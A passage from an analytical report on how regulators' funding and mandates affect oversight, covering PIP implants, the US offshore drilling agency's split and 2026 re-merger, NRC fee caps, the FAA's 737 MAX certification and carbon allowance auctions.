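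The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold breast implants under a certificate from TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body. In March 2010, after reports of unusually frequent ruptures, French government inspectors visited the factory and found that PIP had been filling implants with cheaper industrial silicone instead of the approved gel. Hundreds of thousands of women had received PIP implants. TÜV Rheinland visited the company eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with advance notice, and never inspected its business records or had the implants tested. A French court convicted PIP's founder of fraud in 2013.

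A certifier that wants to keep a client has a reason not to visit unannounced or ask for the client's invoices. But PIP also deliberately hid the industrial silicone, and the law at the time didn't generally require surprise visits, as the EU's Court of Justice confirmed in 2017. The court added that a certifier must investigate if it has evidence that a device may break the rules. A tax-funded inspector who announced every visit might have missed the fraud too. The case is consistent with the Gujarat findings, but it is weak evidence about the effect of fees.

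The EU later tightened its rules through the Medical Device Regulation, which took full effect in May 2021. The regulation required notified bodies to visit manufacturers unannounced at least once every five years and to test product samples. It generally barred a lead auditor from covering the same manufacturer for more than three years in a row, and it prohibited notified bodies from linking their assessors' pay to the results. Manufacturers could no longer apply to two notified bodies at once for the same assessment, and they had to disclose any earlier refusal.

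The regulation still let manufacturers choose and pay their notified bodies. Gujarat's old system also had a three-year limit, yet false reports were common. In Gujarat's re-checks, a separate college repeated the auditor's measurements and could catch false reporting. In Europe, the notified body makes the surprise visits itself, so they may expose a dishonest manufacturer but are less likely to expose a lenient certifier. The public authorities that supervise notified bodies are responsible for detecting leniency, partly by reviewing samples of the bodies' files.

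## The case of offshore drilling, where one agency leased, taxed and inspected

From 1982 to 2010, the Minerals Management Service (MMS), part of the US Department of the Interior, sold companies the right to drill for oil and gas at sea, collected the government's share of what they produced, and inspected their rigs. By the end, it had about 1,600 employees. On 20 April 2010, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon, a rig drilling a well for BP in the Gulf of Mexico, killed 11 workers. The well leaked more than four million barrels of oil before engineers capped it in July. Within a month of the explosion, the Secretary of the Interior ordered MMS to be broken up. Many critics argued that an agency that raised so much money from drilling could not police it.

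A company usually won a lease by bidding cash at an auction. It paid rent until the lease produced oil or gas, then paid a royalty, which was a percentage of the value of production. Before drilling, it needed the Minerals Management Service (MMS) to approve an exploration plan and a permit for each well. MMS's offshore division, based mostly around New Orleans, ran the auctions, approved the plans and permits, and inspected the rigs. A separate revenue division in Lakewood, Colorado, collected the royalties, including those from federal and tribal land onshore.

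The government had created MMS because it was losing royalty money, not because drilling was unsafe. Carrigan recounts in *Reform in Real Time*, a study of the agency's break-up, that the US Geological Survey, an agency of scientists, had collected royalties badly until then. An independent panel accused the Survey of costing the government hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Interior Secretary James Watt moved royalty collection to a new agency staffed with finance professionals, and put offshore leasing and inspection there too. The main complaint at the time was that he hadn't included onshore leasing.

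### Who kept the oil money

MMS sent about $13 billion a year to the US Treasury. Time magazine called the agency the country's second-largest source of revenue, after the tax service.

The agency kept very little of the money it collected. For fiscal year 2010, Congress gave MMS a budget of about $350 million and let it cover roughly $167 million of that from offshore rents and fees, which was nearly half its budget but only about 1 percent of its collections. Auction bids and royalties were far larger and went to the Treasury, apart from shares that the law set aside for states, tribes and conservation.

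Congress also fixed in advance the maximum MMS could keep. If its newer charges brought in less than expected, the agency could make up the difference from the rents on older leases. The marginal revenue from approving one more lease or well was therefore close to zero for the agency, though not for the government. Suppose a new well will produce 50,000 barrels a day, oil sells for $80 a barrel, and the royalty is 18.75 percent, the usual rate for new Gulf leases at the time. A safety review that delays the well by 30 days postpones $22.5 million in royalties but does not change the agency's budget.

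MMS therefore differed from the patent office, which could spend much of what it earned by granting patents. If money influenced MMS, it was probably because Congress and the White House wanted the Treasury's share, or because officials took pride in how much they raised.

### The case against the combined agency

In January 2011, President Obama's National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill published its full report, which described a "built-in incentive" for MMS to promote drilling. The law required the agency to pursue the "expeditious and orderly development" of offshore resources while protecting workers and the environment, but gave little guidance on how to balance the two. According to the commission, political demand for lease revenue and industry pressure for faster permits pushed MMS towards development over many years.

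The best evidence for this is two safety measures that MMS proposed but failed to put in place before the spill. Under several administrations, it tried to require each company to have a documented system for managing all its risks, including those its contractors created. The industry objected, and MMS did not adopt the rule until September 2010. MMS also proposed to collect more data on accidents, but dropped the idea when the White House budget office agreed with companies that it would cost too much. Companies therefore had no legal duty to report near misses or uncontrolled releases of oil and gas, which might have warned of a larger accident.

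In both cases the agency wanted the stricter rule and outsiders stopped it. This counts somewhat against the theory that raising revenue had made MMS lenient. It fits better with the commission's complaint that MMS had too little money and expertise to resist the industry. Federal rules at the time didn't require the pressure test that the crew misread a few hours before the explosion.

The commission traced the immediate causes of the blowout to mistakes by BP and two contractors, Halliburton and Transocean. It did not tie any particular approval for the BP well to a desire for revenue. It argued that years of pressure had left the agency unable to catch such mistakes, which is plausible but hard to test with a single accident.

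The chain of command at MMS would have put drilling in conflict with safety even if the government had collected no royalties on offshore oil. *Why Agencies Fail*, a blog post about MMS that draws on New York Times reporting, points out that the law gave the agency's lead engineer the power to approve drilling plans, so environmental scientists who wanted changes had to persuade him.

### What Congress had been asking for

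Carrigan argues that MMS was doing what elected politicians and the public had wanted for fifteen years. He counted the non-budget congressional hearings at which someone from MMS or its successors testified. Many hearings covered several subjects, so the columns don't add up to the totals.

| Period | All hearings | Regulation | Environment | Leasing | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1982–1995 | 77 | 22 | 41 | 25 | 24 |
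| 1996–2009 | 41 | 1 | 13 | 14 | 20 |
| 2010 | 14 | 13 | 8 | 4 | 1 |
| 2011 | 12 | 7 | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| 2012 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 0 |

The only hearing on regulation between 1996 and 2009 was mainly about drilling on land. Auditors also focused on revenue. From 1986 to 2009, GAO published 34 reports on the agency's revenue collection and seven on its management of offshore energy.

Congress and two presidents also encouraged more offshore drilling. In 1995, Congress waived royalties on many new deep-water leases in the Gulf, and MMS later credited the waiver with record-breaking lease sales in 1997 and 1998. In 2006, Congress told MMS to try to lease 8.3 million acres within a year, nearly 70 percent of which had been off limits. President Bush opened almost all federal waters to exploration in 2008, and President Obama announced his own expansion of offshore drilling three weeks before the explosion.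 Public opinion had also shifted toward economic growth. In an April 1990 Gallup poll, Americans who would protect the environment even at some cost to the economy outnumbered those who put growth first by almost four to one. By early 2010, those who put growth first led by 15 points.

Carrigan also disputes some commonly cited evidence that MMS had become too close to the industry. In 2008, the Interior Department's inspector general reported that employees had accepted parties, trips and event tickets from oil companies, and that two had sexual relationships with industry contacts. These employees worked in a group of about 50 people in the Colorado revenue division, which took some royalties as oil instead of cash, and they didn't inspect rigs.

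But the offshore division had its own scandal. In May 2010, the inspector general reported that inspectors in the Lake Charles office in Louisiana had accepted meals and sports tickets from companies they regulated, mostly before 2007. One had inspected a company's platforms four times while negotiating for a job there. This was ordinary capture through gifts and the revolving door, and it involved the people responsible for safety. We can learn little from it about the effect of revenue, because companies can give inspectors gifts whether or not the agency collects royalties.

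### How far revenue explains the failure

The royalty waiver of 1995 is evidence against a simple revenue motive, because the government gave up royalties to get more drilling. The evidence isn't conclusive, since the Treasury could have hoped to gain money overall. Companies would bid more at auction for a royalty-free lease, and some might not have drilled in deep water without the waiver. But the waiver fits a desire for more domestic oil at least as well as a desire for revenue.

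MMS's poor record as a tax collector is further evidence that it did not put revenue above everything else. Congress and GAO complained for more than twenty years about missing payments and neglected audits. The revenue and offshore divisions had trouble even sharing production data, so it is hard to believe that the tax collectors in Colorado were pressuring the inspectors in Louisiana.

The hearings are weaker evidence than the drop from 22 to one suggests. The total number of hearings fell by almost half between the two periods, and Congress had little visible reason to worry about safety, since federal offshore operations spilled about 121,000 barrels in the 35 years from 1975 to 2009, compared with more than 430,000 in the previous ten years. Hearings also show only what interested Congress, not whether it would have accepted a stricter agency, although MMS's failure to get the two rules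 suggests Congress wouldn't have given such an agency much help.

Carrigan's account explains more of the record, but it doesn't rule out revenue as a cause. The politicians who pressed for drilling also decided how to spend the Treasury's receipts, and his evidence doesn't separate their interest in that money from their interest in cheap fuel, jobs or votes. If revenue did matter, it mostly influenced these politicians rather than the agency, and reorganising the agency could do little about that.

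### Three bodies in the same offices

Interior Secretary Ken Salazar split MMS in stages. In October 2010, the revenue division became the Office of Natural Resources Revenue. A year later, the offshore division became the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management (BOEM), which ran lease sales and reviewed companies' exploration plans, and the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE), which issued drilling permits and inspected rigs.

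Daily work changed little, according to Carrigan. The revenue division was already separate, so it mostly got a new name. BOEM and BSEE stayed in the same New Orleans office and shared a computer system. A task force identified 49 points where the two depended on each other and arranged for them to keep sharing information. A senior official told GAO that staff would still be able to "walk down the hall" to settle problems with colleagues in the other bureau.

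Much of this comes from a GAO audit published in July 2012, less than a year after the bureaus separated, which was too early to show what separate directors and budgets might do over a decade. Inspectors also need to know what the leasing staff know about a site, so co-operation between the bureaus wasn't a failure in itself.

Carrigan thinks a mostly symbolic reform may have been the right one, because it avoided locking in a policy to suit a public mood that soon passed. By March 2011, Americans favoured energy production over the environment by nine points, the widest margin in the history of that Gallup question. The argument is less persuasive for a safety regulator than for energy policy in general, because a regulator has to keep preventing blowouts after the public has stopped worrying about them.

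The break-up also brought new funding and rules. Congress approved $29 million in emergency funds, and the Obama administration asked for another $91 million, of which $25 million would come from inspection fees. The new rules covered well design, blowout preventers and the safety systems that the industry had resisted. If drilling became safer after 2011, these measures could explain the improvement even if the new structure had no effect.

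GAO's later audits give little reason to credit the structure, and they suggest that an agency responsible only for safety can still do that job poorly. In 2011, GAO added Interior's management of oil and gas to its list of high-risk government programmes. In 2016, it reported that BSEE still used investigation procedures from before the spill and had not fixed long-standing weaknesses in how it investigated accidents and enforced its rules. In 2017, GAO asked for stronger commitment from the bureau's leaders.

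The commission had wanted a more independent safety office. In NPR's *Oil Spill Commission*, the commission's co-chair William Reilly welcomed the separation of revenue from regulation but called it "not enough". He wanted the head of safety to serve a fixed term, so that the director would not lose the job when the political mood changed. Under Salazar's order, BSEE's director had no fixed term and answered to the same assistant secretary as BOEM's director.

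### Britain and Norway

Britain had separated these roles more fully twenty years earlier. On 6 July 1988, explosions and fire destroyed Piper Alpha, an oil platform in the North Sea, and killed 167 people. At the time, the Department of Energy was responsible for both developing the country's oil and inspecting platforms. One of its inspectors had visited Piper Alpha the month before the disaster. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, found that the department's inspections of the platform were too superficial to be of much use as a test of its safety.

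Cullen recommended moving responsibility for offshore safety to the Health and Safety Executive, the national regulator of workplace safety, and the government did so in 1991. This dealt with the dual mandate, because the inspectors now worked for an organisation that had no part in energy policy and answered to a different minister. But since 1999 the executive has charged offshore operators hourly fees for its staff's time, so it depends partly on money from the companies it regulates.

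Norway divided its Petroleum Directorate in January 2004. The directorate continued to manage oil and gas resources, and a new Petroleum Safety Authority, under the labour ministry, took over safety. The old directorate had already reported to one ministry on resources and another on safety, so the change was smaller than it looks.

In 2013, after Deepwater Horizon, the European Union adopted a directive requiring member states to keep offshore safety decisions independent of licensing, economic development and revenue collection, with some flexibility for countries that have only a few installations. The directive treats licensing and revenue collection as separate sources of conflict, which the American debate often combined.

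Offshore safety outcomes were better under the European regulators, but the data can't establish that separation was the reason. The commission found that Britain and Norway had stricter rules and a better safety record than the United States, NPR reported. According to the commission's full report, offshore workers in US waters were more than four times as likely to die per hour worked between 2004 and 2009 as those in European waters, although many of the same companies operated in both. MMS handled both leasing and inspection throughout those years.

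The comparison has several weaknesses. The United States had the highest reported fatality rate among its peers but the lowest reported injury rate, so the commission suspected that American companies were not reporting many injuries. Deaths are harder to hide, but there are few in most years, so one bad accident can change a country's rate. The countries also regulated differently. After Piper Alpha, Britain required each operator to submit a "safety case", a document showing that it had identified the major hazards of a particular installation and could control them. American rules mostly specified equipment and procedures. Britain introduced safety cases soon after it moved the inspectors, so comparing its record before and after 1988 can't separate the effects of the two reforms.

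Norway should be a better test because it divided its regulator in 2004 without such a large change in the rules, though little may have changed for the inspectors because the ministries had already been separated. In November 2004, a gas blowout at the Snorre A platform nearly caused a disaster, but one near miss can't show whether the new agency was working. Norway's auditor general offered more useful criticism in 2019, reporting that the authority's supervision had limited effect on companies' safety work in some cases.

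### Leasing and safety reunited in 2026

On 3 April 2026, less than fifteen years after the United States separated BOEM and BSEE, Interior Secretary Doug Burgum announced that he would combine them. The department said that this would increase efficiency and speed up permits, according to AP's *Trump administration to rejoin offshore drilling agencies separated after 2010 Gulf oil* (2026). The offshore industry's trade association welcomed the merger as an end to delays and inconsistent decisions by two overlapping bureaus. The Center for Biological Diversity, an environmental group, predicted that it would fast-track risky projects.

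Burgum signed the order on 10 July. *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger* (Stevenson, 2026) reports that people who had investigated offshore regulation after the 2010 spill warned that the merger could weaken oversight. Two days before the signing, Democrats in Congress had asked for an investigation into the plan (Northey and Stevenson, 2026, *Dems request probe of offshore agency reorganization*). Salazar had divided MMS by order, without a new law, so Burgum could reverse most of that division in the same way.

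The Department of the Interior's order *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration* puts the new bureau's leasing and safety work under one director but keeps the revenue office separate to avoid conflicts of interest. In the order, Burgum argues that reviews of Deepwater Horizon mainly blamed the companies' operations, not the structure of MMS. His account is selective. The commission traced the immediate causes to the companies, but it also concluded that combining so many duties had weakened MMS and made it easier for outsiders to influence.

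The order also keeps the less useful of the two separations. The revenue office collects what companies already owe, and it can't raise more by approving a well. The leasing staff create revenue by selling leases, which bring in bids, rents and eventually royalties. Keeping the revenue office separate protects the accounts from interference, but it does little to protect safety decisions from the people who want a lease to produce.

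Carrigan's findings suggest that the merger might change as little as the split did. Most of the staff already shared buildings, and the order leaves the safety rules in force. In 2012 the two bureaus still shared a computer system, but the Department of the Interior now justifies the merger partly by the cost of duplicate leadership and computer systems. The bureaus apparently became more separate after 2012, so the merger may undo more than the early audit suggests.

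Staffing and the volume of leasing may matter more than the merger. The two bureaus had 1,500 full-time employees under the Biden administration and about 1,000 by April 2026, according to Saving Seafood (2026), a fishing-industry news site. Their work is growing. The new bureau is considering a sale of seabed mineral rights (Marine Minerals Administration, *MMA Advances Potential Minerals Lease Sale Off Northern Mariana Islands*, 2026), and Congress has required 30 lease sales in the Gulf and six in Alaska's Cook Inlet over the coming decades (Schuler, *Trump Administration Moves to Reunify Offshore Regulators Split After Deepwater Horizon Disaster*, 2026). Congress has therefore decided much of the leasing volume itself. The bureau can still refuse an unsafe well, but it can't respond to a shortage of inspectors by cancelling the required sales.

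The order gives the bureau's director nine months, until April 2027, to settle its internal structure, including who has authority over safety enforcement. If the head of safety reports directly to the director and can refuse a permit without the leasing staff's agreement, some of the old separation could survive inside the merged bureau. The director must also report to the secretary by July 2027 on what the bureau has done to expand and modernise inspections.

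## Nuclear power and aviation after regulation was split from promotion

The United States broke up its offshore drilling agency in 2010, repeating a reform it had made in nuclear power in 1974. Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in 1946 and opened nuclear power to private companies in 1954. From then on the AEC had to both promote atomic energy and control it, according to *Energy Reorganization Act*, a law-journal article on the 1974 reform. The AEC charged no licence fees until 1968, and taxpayers always paid for most of its work, so the conflict between these duties had little to do with permit revenue.

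The conflict was clearest in a dispute over the emergency cooling system, which floods a reactor's core with water if a pipe breaks. In small-scale tests in Idaho in 1970 and 1971, the water failed to reach the core. The AEC issued interim rules and kept licensing plants. At public hearings that began in 1972, some of its own specialists testified that they doubted the rules were adequate. The AEC's safety reviewers couldn't easily settle the question because the division that developed reactors also controlled the safety research budget, and its head preferred to spend money on a future type of reactor.

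President Ford signed the Energy Reorganization Act on 11 October 1974. Wellock and Boyle (2025), historians at the two successor agencies, explain that it divided the AEC into the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and an energy research agency that became part of the Department of Energy in 1977. The NRC took over licensing and safety in January 1975, with its own research office. In a blog post, the NRC (2014) credits this separation with leading to credible oversight of the industry.

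The NRC is hardly a neutral judge of that, and an early official investigation was much more critical. In March 1979, part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The presidential commission that investigated found that the NRC had sometimes put the industry's convenience ahead of safety, and that some of the AEC's promotional attitude had survived. Many of the NRC's staff had come from the AEC, and four years after the law changed their duties, they still worked partly as they had before.

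### Who pays for the NRC

Taxpayers still paid most of the NRC's budget in the 1970s. The same 1990 budget law that made the patent office fund itself from fees also required the NRC to recover about 100 percent of its costs from the companies it regulated.

For fiscal year 2026, Congress gave the NRC $971.5 million and excluded $152.6 million of it from that requirement, according to the NRC's *Fee Schedules; Fee Recovery for Fiscal Year 2026* (2026). After small billing adjustments, that left $818.8 million to collect. The agency planned to raise $188.2 million from hourly charges for work on particular companies' cases and $630.6 million from annual fees, a form of levy. Each of the country's 95 operating power reactors owes $5,879,000 for the year, including a charge for spent fuel and decommissioning.

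The standard hourly rate is $337. Since October 2025, companies applying to license advanced reactors have paid a reduced rate, now $154, which covers the reviewers' salaries and benefits but not the agency's overhead.

Those rates make it possible to price a review. A design certification approves a reactor design that companies can then use at many sites. The six reviews in the NRC's *New Reactors Business Line Fee Estimates* (2025) took an average of 179,395 staff hours, so an average review would cost

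179,395 × $337 ≈ $60.5 million

at today's standard rate, or $27.6 million at the reduced one. The quickest of the six took 108,000 hours and the slowest took 257,104, which would cost $36.4 million and $86.6 million at the standard rate. The applicant pays for the hours whether the NRC approves the design or rejects it.

### Does charging by the hour reward delay?

President Trump criticised this system in Executive Order 14300, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025), claiming that hourly charges and long reviews "maximize fees while throttling nuclear power development". According to the order, 133 reactors that the government authorised between 1954 and 1978 were completed, but only two authorised since then have entered commercial operation.

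The fee rules don't support the first part of that claim. The NRC sets its annual fees to cover whatever the hourly charges leave unpaid:

annual fees = budget − exclusions − hourly charges

If reviewers spend another 10,000 hours on an application at the standard rate, the applicant pays $3.37 million more. Other companies' annual fees fall by the same total amount, or about $35,000 per operating reactor if those reactors get the whole reduction, so the NRC's total income does not change. Conversely, in fiscal year 2026 the NRC expected to collect less in hourly fees from power reactors, partly because it had sped up licence renewals, and this helped raise the annual fee.

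Existing plant owners are therefore the companies with a financial interest in slow reviews. They pay smaller annual fees when a newcomer's review takes longer, and they face less competition. That fits Stigler's theory that established firms favour barriers to entry. But the fee saving is tiny compared with the value of a reactor, and some of these owners want new licences themselves.

A weaker version of the critics' argument still holds. Even if hourly billing doesn't reward delay, it does little to discourage it, because the applicant pays for wasted time. Over several years, long reviews could also help managers justify a larger staff when they ask Congress for money, as Niskanen's theory would predict.

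Full cost recovery can't have started the large fall in reactor licensing, which came before 1990. Electricity demand had slowed, construction costs and interest rates had risen, and Three Mile Island had made regulators and investors more cautious. Fees could still have discouraged later projects.

Hourly fees would probably discourage unfamiliar designs most. The first company to propose a new type of reactor pays for reviewers to learn how it works, and later applicants get some of the benefit free. That benefit can be large. The NRC permitted a Kairos Power test reactor in 2023, then finished reviewing a similar Kairos project, Hermes 2, nearly four months early and with about 60 percent fewer resources, Nuclear Engineering International reported. Subsidising the first review therefore makes sense even if hourly billing causes no delay.

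The fee is also a small part of what a new design costs. NuScale said it spent more than $500 million preparing the material for the first certification of its small modular reactor. Most of that money went toward proving what the rules required, and a lower hourly rate would not have reduced it.

### The other explanations for slow reviews

Plant owners complain about the regulator's questions as well as its bills. In NBC Los Angeles' *Trump signs orders to overhaul Nuclear Regulatory Commission, speed reactor deployment*, Joe Dominguez, the head of Constellation, the largest US operator of nuclear plants, called regulatory delay the industry's biggest problem and said the industry was answering "silly questions, not the important ones". In his order, Trump similarly accuses the NRC of guarding against remote risks without considering the harm of having less nuclear power. This complaint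 about caution would apply equally to an agency funded by taxpayers.

Defenders of the NRC point out that the law itself adds steps. Before the agency can permit a new plant, it must hold a hearing even if nobody objects, study the environmental effects, and get a report from the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, an independent panel of experts.

Applicants can also delay their own reviews. In January 2022 the NRC rejected an application from the reactor developer Oklo because the company had not supplied enough information about possible accidents and safety systems. When the agency scheduled its review of TerraPower's Kemmerer plant in Wyoming, it assumed that the company would answer a first round of questions within 30 days and a second within 45, according to the NRC's *US SFR Owner, LLC* (2024), a letter to the company.

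The Kemmerer review is useful evidence because the NRC billed by the hour throughout and still finished early. The final safety evaluation was due in August 2026, according to the letter, but staff completed it in November 2025. King (2025), in *Staff's Statement in Support of the Uncontested Hearing*, attributes the speed to a dedicated core team, extensive audits, shorter documents and close work with the advisory committee. The NRC's lawyers also reviewed only the parts that staff considered riskiest.

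The early finish shows that other pressures, in this case demands for speed from Congress and the White House, can outweigh any reward for taking longer. But one case can't show that hourly billing never causes delay, or that the faster review was equally careful. King, then the NRC's acting executive director, writes that the staff took no shortcuts on safety, and the advisory committee supported the permit. However, the permit allows only construction, and the committee listed several matters to examine more closely before the plant can operate, including sodium fires and the system that cools the reactor without pumps.

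### A mission to regulate without unnecessary limits

Congress changed the NRC's fees and mission in the ADVANCE Act of July 2024. The Act created the reduced hourly rate, and in fiscal year 2026 the NRC excluded $19.4 million of related overheads from the sum it must recover from industry. The Act also requires the NRC to regulate efficiently, in a way that "does not unnecessarily limit" nuclear power or its benefits to society.

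Those words do not necessarily bring back a dual mandate, because an agency can avoid unnecessary limits without trying to expand the industry. Trump's order of May 2025 went further. It declared that the NRC's mission "shall include facilitating nuclear power while ensuring reactor safety", and it set a national goal of quadrupling nuclear capacity to 400 gigawatts by 2050. The order presents this mission as what Congress directed, but the statutory words it quotes do not require the NRC to facilitate nuclear power.

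The order also told the NRC to rewrite its regulations within 18 months. The agency must decide on a new reactor within 18 months and on the continued operation of an existing one within a year. Limits on its hourly charges are supposed to enforce those deadlines.

### What the fee caps change

The fee caps took effect on 1 October 2026. The standard cap for certifying a completely new design is $33,566,000, and the cap for an advanced reactor is $16,968,000. At today's rate, all six reviews in the NRC's historical table would have exceeded the standard cap.

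The two caps also reveal how much work the NRC now expects to do. If they assume the same staff hours and the same spending on contractors, the difference between them comes only from the hourly rates:

($33,566,000 − $16,968,000) / ($337 − $154) ≈ 90,700 hours

That is about half the historical average, and it leaves about $3 million for contractors. The NRC says it based the caps on past reviews, excluding unusual cases, and allowed for efficiencies it has achieved or expects.

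If a review exceeds its cap and the applicant isn't at fault, neither the applicant nor other licence holders will pay for the extra hours. The NRC says it will continue the review and can use its power to exclude activities from fee recovery, which in practice means taxpayers would cover the cost. Congress sets the agency's budget before the fees come in, so an overrun wouldn't immediately cost the agency money. Staff would instead be under pressure because they would have to explain the overrun to managers, Congress and the White House.

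Companies and other commenters on the proposal warned that staff might avoid work likely to exceed a fee cap, and that applicants might respond slowly once they knew the most they could pay. The NRC disagreed and predicted that caps would make staff identify important safety questions earlier. Both could happen, but a reviewer who finds a new problem when fees are near the cap has a reason not to pursue it. The drug reviewers who approved more medicines just before a deadline had a similar incentive.

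The NRC can raise a cap only for "applicant failure", meaning a problem that a diligent applicant could have controlled, that the agency didn't cause, and that adds substantial delay or work. This gives staff a reason to blame the applicant for an overrun. The applicant has 45 days to dispute a new cap.

### How independent the NRC is in late 2026

The NRC left the decision deadlines to a later rule, but it has already changed its hearing rules to fit them. Under a rule published on 3 November 2026, disputes over the most complex applications will usually follow an 18-month schedule, and disputes over many simpler applications will follow a 12-month one, according to the National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026). The rule covers proceedings that the agency announces on or after 3 December.

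Another new rule ties the NRC more closely to the Department of Energy, which inherited the AEC's job of promoting nuclear power. Companies seeking a commercial licence may now reuse analysis and test data from reactors that the Department of Energy or the Department of Defense has authorised. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD data* reports that opponents feared the change could bypass independent civilian oversight, partly because some of the data might be classified. The NRC replied that it would still review every application independently and had not lowered any safety standard. Reusing sound test data is sensible, but the effect on oversight will depend on how often NRC reviewers challenge what another department has accepted.

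NRC staff will have fewer experienced colleagues. At a congressional hearing in May 2026, Commissioner Bradley Crowell said the agency was losing "the very senior, most experienced folks" and that interns and fellows would replace them. The White House budget proposal for fiscal year 2027 would cut nearly 200 more full-time jobs. The order also told the NRC to shrink the advisory committee to the legal minimum, and in November the agency narrowed the committee's role, according to The Vanguard USA's *NRC Issues Pathway for DOE-Tested Reactors, Radiant FONSI* (2026).

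The president also has more influence over the commissioners. When Trump signed the order, the White House said it would not remove any of the five. Three weeks later he dismissed one, Christopher Hanson, whose term had years left. An earlier order had already made independent agencies' rules subject to White House review. None of this gives the NRC more money for approving reactors, but a commissioner who fears dismissal has a much stronger personal reason to approve one than any fee could create.

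POWER's *How Trump’s EO 14300 Is Reshaping NRC Nuclear Licensing and Regulation* (2026) lists results that the NRC's supporters can cite from the first year after the order, including the Kemmerer permit, 18 licence renewals and approval to restart the closed Palisades plant in Michigan. These results measure the speed and volume of licensing rather than safety. Serious reactor accidents are so rare that even a large rise in risk might not show in accident records for decades.

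### Aviation loses half of its dual mandate

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft and oversees airlines in the United States, also began with a duty to promote its industry. On 11 May 1996, a plane operated by ValuJet, a fast-growing discount airline, caught fire and crashed in Florida, killing all 110 people aboard. Months earlier, some FAA staff had suggested re-examining whether the airline was fit to fly. Critics blamed the agency's dual mandate to promote aviation and keep it safe, and the Secretary of Transportation asked Congress to make safety the FAA's only mission.

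Congress removed the FAA's duty to promote air commerce that October, but the law still tells the agency's head to encourage the development of civil aeronautics. The legislators who negotiated the final text explained that they wanted to correct a public perception of conflict and didn't expect the FAA to alter its organisation or functions.

The FAA has little financial reason to approve an aircraft. Its money comes mainly from taxes on tickets, freight and fuel, plus general taxation, and it doesn't charge American manufacturers for certifying their designs.

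### Boeing's employees and the 737 MAX

Congress has long allowed the FAA to delegate some certification work to private individuals, because the agency could never employ enough engineers to check every part of an airliner. Many of these people worked for the manufacturers, but the FAA appointed them individually and dealt with them directly. From 2009, under a new system, Boeing chose and managed the members of its own certification unit. By the time of the 737 MAX accidents, the unit had about 1,500 members, and an FAA office of a few dozen people oversaw it.

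Boeing added software to the 737 MAX that could push the plane's nose down without pilot input. The software relied on one sensor at a time. During development, Boeing made it much more powerful, but the FAA engineers responsible for certification didn't fully understand the change. Boeing also persuaded the agency to leave the software out of the pilots' manual. Faulty sensor readings triggered it on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

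A panel of experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities reported in October 2019 that the FAA had not known enough about the software to judge it properly. The panel also found signs that Boeing had put undue pressure on members of the company's certification unit. In a 2016 internal Boeing survey, 39 percent of the unit members who responded said they had felt such pressure. The House transportation committee's majority staff concluded in September 2020 that Boeing had made faulty assumptions and withheld information, and that FAA oversight was grossly insufficient. In 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about the software.

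That deception makes it harder to conclude that the FAA was captured, since an honest regulator can approve a dangerous plane if the manufacturer hides the danger. Two other official findings are harder to explain by deception. The House investigators found that FAA managers had overruled their own engineers on safety questions after Boeing objected. And in December 2018, after the first crash, an FAA analysis estimated that the MAX might have about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime if nobody fixed the software. The agency let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix because it believed warnings to pilots would control the risk in the meantime, and the second crash came three months later.

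### Capture without a fee

The FAA case shows that removing permit revenue is not enough to keep a regulator independent. Managers gave way to Boeing although the agency earned nothing by doing so. Boeing knew far more than the FAA about its own aircraft, and it wanted approval quickly because it was competing with a new Airbus model. Congress was also putting pressure on the FAA. In October 2018, three weeks before the Lion Air crash, it passed a law encouraging the agency to delegate more work to manufacturers.

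The people who checked Boeing's work still had a financial conflict of interest because they depended on Boeing for their salaries and promotions, much as Gujarat's auditors had depended on the factories that hired them. Delegation had moved the conflict from the agency's budget to the pay of individual engineers, so examining the FAA's income alone would not have revealed it. A licensing agency with neutral funding could recreate the same problem by asking developers to test their own products.

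American airlines went almost sixteen years, from February 2009 to January 2025, without a major fatal passenger crash. They did so under the same agency and much the same funding, so the two crashes don't show that the FAA was failing everywhere. Certifying a new design may be more vulnerable to capture than overseeing daily flights, because the manufacturer controls most of the information and a single decision can be worth billions of dollars.

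Congress responded in December 2020 by giving the FAA more control over who joins a manufacturer's certification unit and by prohibiting companies from interfering with the members' work. The FAA had already taken back the final safety checks on each new MAX in 2019, and it did the same for the 787 in 2022. In September 2025 it returned part of that work to Boeing, with Boeing and FAA inspectors issuing airworthiness certificates in alternate weeks. If both groups inspect similar planes from the same factory, comparing the defects each finds could show how much it matters who pays the inspector.

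## Permit auctions for carbon and radio spectrum

The NRC and the FAA judge applications one at a time, and neither has to limit how many reactors or aircraft it approves. A government that auctions carbon allowances or radio licences must also decide how many to sell, and the sales can raise billions. These auctions are the closest existing parallel to selling permits for AI computing power by volume. Carbon and spectrum programs differ in how they divide the tasks of setting the total and running the sales.

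| Market | Who sets the quantity | Who runs the sale | Who spends the proceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU carbon | The European Parliament and national ministers, by law | A commercial exchange, under contract | Mostly national governments, plus some EU funds |
| California carbon | The state's air regulator, under targets in state law | The same regulator | The legislature, with a share going to utility customers |
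| US radio spectrum | The communications regulator, unless Congress orders a sale | The same regulator | Congress |

### The European cap

The European Union's Emissions Trading System began in 2005 and covers power stations, heavy industry, many flights and, since 2024, shipping. A company must hand over one allowance for every tonne of carbon dioxide it emits. It may get some allowances free and can buy the rest at auction or from other companies.

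The European Parliament and the Council, where national ministers vote, set the cap by law. The cap falls each year by a percentage of a fixed baseline: 4.3 percent from 2024 to 2027 and 4.4 percent from 2028. If the baseline were 2 billion allowances, a 4.3 percent cut would remove 86 million every year, however far the cap had already fallen.

The European Energy Exchange (EEX), a commercial company, runs most of the auctions and signed a new five-year contract in June 2026, according to Agence Europe's *Commission signs five-year contract with European Energy Exchange AG* (2026). It sells the quantities set in a published calendar and has no power to add to them.

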